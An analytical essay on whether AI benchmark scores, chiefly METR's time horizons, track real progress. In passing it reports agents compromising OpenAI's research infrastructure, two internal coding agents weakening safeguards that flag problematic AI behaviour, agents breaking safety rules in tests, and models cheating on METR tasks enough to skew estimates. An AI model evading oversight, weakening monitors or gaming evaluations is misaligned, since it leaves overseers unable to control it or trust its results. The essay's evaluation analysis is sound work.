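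Arachne Mag treats this as a sign that unreliability limits the value of AI. That may be right, but the same numbers could arise if the agents' code were flawless. A release also needs design, testing, review and decisions about what to build. If coding makes up a share f of the work and becomes v times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/v}$$

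An increase of 180% means that v is 2.8. If coding was 36% of the work, the formula gives an increase of 30%, which is what the study found. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research take up a growing share of people's time and become the bottleneck.

The study therefore shows that activity is a poor measure of output, but it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from bad code. That would require knowing whether each change now takes longer to review and repair. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. App usage is also a demanding test of productivity, because people have limited time to spend on apps, no matter how many apps programmers release.

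The heaviest users of coding agents value them highly. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best ones, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, Infobae reports. These were hypothetical choices by employees of a company that sells such agents, so they are weak evidence of the agents' exact value. Still, the researchers probably wouldn't have answered this way if the agents took up more of their time than they saved.

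### What a success rate leaves out

An average success rate counts every failure equally, even though some failures do much more damage than others. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service that provided isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the restrictions, though other research continued.

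In the months before the shutdown, agents' success rates on researchers' tasks had generally been rising. OpenAI's measurements may not have covered the agents that caused the shutdown, but its ordinary coding agents have caused trouble too. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report of October 20 described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

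A made-up example shows how much one failure can matter. Suppose a company gives agents 100,000 tasks and they succeed at 75%. Each success saves an hour, and each failure takes half an hour to clean up, so the company saves 62,500 hours overall. If one of the failures also stops 1,000 people from working for two weeks, the company loses 80,000 hours, which is more than it saved, even though the success rate is still 75%.

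A task can also count as a success even if the agent did something harmful along the way. ShellBench tests agents on everyday jobs in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and is based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. The tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

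Many companies limit the damage by having people check agents' work often. According to Arachne Mag, Pan and colleagues found in early 2026 that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This prevents many expensive mistakes, but a company may then get little benefit from an agent's ability to work alone for hours. A benchmark gain helps such a company only once managers trust the agent enough to check it less often.

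### Is the gap closing?

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing rapidly, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. As a rough check, the table shows the same line as before fitted to OpenAI's published success rates for March and October.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
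| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's own index by 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, seven months of progress at these rates should have made time horizons 3.1 to 3.8 times as long. The horizon at 50% grew slightly less than that, and the horizon at 80% grew much less.

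The 80% result depends heavily on small differences in the measured success rates, because it comes from extending a line through two points down to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the line would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, so a worse result on long tasks would have made the agents look better at short ones. OpenAI sorts tasks into several bands by length, and a fit to all of them would be more trustworthy. It would still cover only a few months, during which staff changed what they delegated.

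The *Remote Labor Index* points the other way, since the best score rose from almost nothing to two-fifths in 13 months on projects not written as exam questions. However, once a benchmark is well known, developers can train for similar work, and scores on it may then improve more than performance on other work.

There is less evidence from the other large developers. Google concludes in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI has automated some parts of its AI research but has not significantly accelerated it as a whole. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is based on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether success on the company's everyday work accelerated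 as much as its test scores did.

There is little sign that the gap is closing, and only weak evidence that it is growing quickly. At 50% success, the data fit a gap that is roughly constant or widening slowly. A constant gap would amount to a delay of a little under two years if the recent pace continued, because the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months between March and October, and its agents would need that long to reach the 44 hours implied by current benchmarks. If most of the gap arises because newcomers take longer than experts, the delay would be closer to five months.

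## Does the measured trend of steady growth survive these objections?

A gap between tests and real work affects how much a score means. Whether scores rise as steadily as the charts suggest is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what researchers plot. The oldest dispute about how scores grow concerns abilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. If many abilities appear like this, past scores are a poor guide to what the next model can do.

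Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of these jumps. As in LeCun's argument, if errors are independent and each token is right with probability p, a whole answer of n tokens is right with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for answers of three lengths.

| Accuracy per token (%) | 5 tokens all right (%) | 20 tokens all right (%) | 100 tokens all right (%) |
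|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| 95 | 77 | 36 | 1 |
| 98 | 90 | 67 | 13 |
| 99.5 | 98 | 90 | 61 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 90% has halved its error rate, but it still scores almost zero on a test that requires all 100 tokens of an answer to be correct. A later and much smaller gain, from 98% to 99.5%, raises its score from 13% to 61%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

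This convincingly explains many jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run, so the strict score is often the one users care about. The argument also depends on accuracy per token rising smoothly, and a forecast still requires knowing when that accuracy will reach 98%.

Later work suggests that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under a continuous metric. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) showed that multiple-choice scores are especially hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities of the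 wrong options, which change with scale. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 30% to 35%, its answer becomes correct when the most likely wrong option is at 32%, but stays wrong when that option is at 40%.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 has a similar effect on one of the steepest rises of 2026. The benchmark squares the ratio of human to model actions, so halving the number of actions a model needs on a level quadruples its score. A model scores under 2% if it needs eight times as many actions as a person, 6% if it needs four times as many, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 100% if it needs the same number. Part of the climb from under 1% to 81% therefore comes from the squaring, although finishing unfamiliar games in as few actions as a person is still a real change.

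Loss avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but its curve can also be disputed. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's loss graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted measuring the loss on only a small amount of text held back from training.

Whether growth looks steady thus depends on the scale. METR's time horizon has become the best-known evidence for steady growth because people can interpret its scale, which is the time a task takes a person.

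### From human times to a horizon

METR first hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and times them on the tasks. They get the same instructions as the agent and are asked to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

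Next, agents attempt the tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve for each model. If t is the length of a task, its formula is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, because a task of length h gives 1/(1 + 1), and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

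$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β = 1 but only seven and a half minutes when β = 0.5. The 80% horizon therefore depends on the steepness of the curve as well as its position.

METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample.

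METR estimates the horizons first, then plots them against the models' release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the dates play no part in the estimates, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

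The S-shaped curve fitted to each model's results is one of several possible choices. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the curve as a convenient form that is not based on a theory of how reasoning breaks down. The paper also tries assuming a constant failure rate per minute of human time, and gets much the same ranking of models and similar horizons.

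### How uncertain are the horizons?

METR has published a list of weaknesses in its own measure. The table gives the effects METR estimated in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon, about 12 hours.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of two either way |
| Error in the fitting, since corrected | Up to 20% lower |
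| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The set contains few long tasks, and none above 30 hours. In METR (2026), the announcement of version 1.1 of the measure, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Because the set has so few long tasks, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail.

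The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. When a model solves them, METR credits it with completing longer tasks than it has.

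Careless failures on very short tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. The S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make it shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The fitting error that METR corrected in March had a similar effect, because a penalty on steep curves had made all of them a little too shallow.

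Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, although contamination would be the obvious explanation. Most of the difference came from five public machine-learning optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well at optimisation elsewhere. METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

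Another critic, Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers are an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR itself had listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score them, they rarely limit resources or punish mistakes, and they involve no other agents. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many workers. This is a fair objection to reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of someone's job, but a much weaker one to the growth rate, since every model is tested on the same tasks and compared with the same human times.

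### Do tasks get harder as they get longer?

Nguyen and Fithian make a more technical criticism of METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data, and fitted it to results from 26 models.

The spline was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks within that stretch are hardly any harder for a model. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The new method was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it. It mostly changed the estimates for models with horizons between two and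 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals.

They also found that a model's repeated runs on the same task agreed far more often than METR's formula implies. All runs gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent and the fitted success rates were correct. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at ten tasks, and adding runs won't make up for the shortage of long tasks.

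None of this removes the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the result, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. They attribute this to METR's formula, which uses a model's results on every task, so a local flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on software tasks well even where its minutes are not quite right.

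A harder problem is that nobody knows whether the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement could carry a model across the whole range, and the chart would show a tenfold leap. If it rose steeply, progress would appear to stall. The relationship may also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

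### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the task set had become too easy for the best models, so METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's results and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

That compounds to tenfold growth over a year, compared with 3.3-fold for the original seven-month doubling. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's January revision, had already put the pace at ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure is about the same as that earlier estimate, so it gives no sign yet of the slowdown, or of a further acceleration among public models.

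Models did much worse on tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the outcome.

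The likely reason is how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can supply one immediately if the task is to make a program pass its tests. Judging a new research direction may take months, and experts may disagree about the result. This would explain why some models can prove famous conjectures but can't propose a useful evaluation.

We can't tell how bad the first result is without knowing how many proposals by people the same staff would have accepted, because most research ideas are not very good. Two tests are also far too few to represent judgement in general. But their results are consistent with the behaviour of the agents that abandoned their research plans after quick tests on poor data.

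### A wrong level and a wrong slope

Suppose the measured horizon M is the true horizon T multiplied by a bias B. Between two dates, 0 and 1, the growth is then

$$\log\frac{M_1}{M_0} = \log\frac{T_1}{T_0} + \log\frac{B_1}{B_0}$$

If the bias stays the same, the last term is zero, so a constant error moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

This is why the huge uncertainty about individual horizons has so little effect on the long-run trend. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, 35 months later. The table shows how the average doubling time over that period depends on the estimate for Opus 4.6, assuming four minutes is right for GPT-4.

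| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Growth since GPT-4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, the bottom of the interval | 75-fold | 5.6 months |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks only | 108-fold | 5.2 months |
| 12 hours, the published estimate | 180-fold | 4.7 months |
| 66 hours, the top of the interval | 990-fold | 3.5 months |

The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, but the doubling times differ only by a factor of 1.6. A harsher test would apply the 35%, 40% and 30% corrections from METR's list all at once to Opus 4.6 and none of them to GPT-4, though this probably counts some problems twice. Opus 4.6's horizon would fall to just over three hours, but the doubling time would still be 6.2 months.

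METR's November update found the same thing more systematically. In its robustness checks, Kinniment and colleagues found that the choice of method could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The time-horizon chart can support a claim about growth over several years, but an apparent acceleration in its last two or three points is mostly noise. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six hours. The published estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice that, but its interval runs from slightly below GPT-5.2's horizon to eleven times as long.

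### What could bend the slope?

A bias can account for part of the trend only if it keeps growing. The table shows how fast it would have to grow each year if measured horizons grow tenfold a year. Shares of the growth are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so if a bias explains half the growth, it multiplies the measured horizon by √10 each year, and real progress multiplies it by another √10.

| Share of growth due to bias | Yearly growth of the bias | True yearly growth | True doubling time |
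|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 7.9-fold | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 1.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| 75% | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 14.4 months |

If bias accounted for half the measured growth rate, measured horizons would be ten times too long after two years and 32 times too long after three, on top of any bias at the start. True horizons would still double about every seven months, the rate that made METR's chart famous in 2025.

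Most of the artefacts found in benchmarks can't grow steadily enough to produce the measured trend. The errors in an answer key don't change over time, and broken tasks mostly hide progress. Testers who don't know the project work more slowly, which makes every task look longer for old and new models alike.

That last bias is constant only if it is the same for short and long tasks. Newer models' horizons depend most on the longest tasks, whose times are estimated. If METR overestimates those times, each generation of models benefits more than the one before. This could plausibly double or triple the horizon of a model that can complete tasks near the longest in the set. But to keep explaining half the growth, the overestimate would have to grow by another factor of three every year.

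Contamination can raise a score only so far, because a score can't pass 100%. On METR's average curve, a 3.2-fold increase in the horizon corresponds to a rise in success from 50% to about 73% on tasks of a given length. If bias inflated the horizon by that much each year, then after two years a model with a true success rate of 50% would have to score 88%. That 38-point difference is far more than the five to 14 points that contamination seems to add to well-known public tests, and about 85% of METR's tasks are private.

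Cheating is the artefact that could bias the estimates enough to produce the measured growth. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varied nearly 25-fold depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. A bias that grew 3.2-fold a year would take almost three years to get that large. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, has people review the suspicious runs, and corrects the scores, so the published trend includes only cheating that the reviewers miss. Nobody knows how much they miss or whether that amount is growing.

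A widening gap between checkable work and other work is harder to rule out, because it could exist even if the scores are correct. If companies train models mostly on tasks with automatic checks, ability on those tasks may grow faster than ability on work that needs judgement, and a chart made only of checkable tasks would overstate general progress by more each year. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, which suggests a constant gap, but most of those tests also had checkable answers.

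OpenAI's internal success rates give a rough idea of the size of the bias. Between March and October, the 50% horizon in those data grew more slowly than benchmarks implied, which corresponds to a bias growing 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, that could explain between a tenth and a little over a quarter of a tenfold annual rise. Naam's figures for 80% success would imply a much faster-growing bias, but they rest on a long extrapolation. On this evidence, useful ability is growing somewhat more slowly than the chart suggests, but still fast.

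### Is growth speeding up at Anthropic?

An acceleration is a change in the slope, so a bias in the measurements could create a false one only if the bias itself started growing faster. A steadily growing bias makes a real acceleration look proportionally smaller. Suppose a company's true rate of progress rises from 5 points a year to 10, and the bias adds 5 points a year throughout. The measured rate then rises from 10 to 15, an increase of half, when the true rate doubled.

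METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that progress has sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

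The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which gives a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That result depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at released models could argue for one step up, at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate.

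The choice of starting period matters as much. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that rate was 20% below a more typical one, growth has accelerated by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the typical rate, instead of 1.9. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals, which doesn't advance the field's frontier.

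Explanations of the acceleration also differ. METR mostly credits the use of AI in research, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but companies can also spend money on researchers and experiments.

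Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. The two figures are still compatible, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

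Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted may not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. In Anthropic's main statement on the report, quoted by Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much".

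METR's most important caveat is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has been a main source of recent gains, so the bias could have started to grow faster at about the same time as the index did. The index could also understate the improvement if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. The doubling is therefore fairly good evidence about work like writing code to a specification, but much weaker evidence about choosing which experiment to run, where the models still fell short in METR's tests two weeks later.
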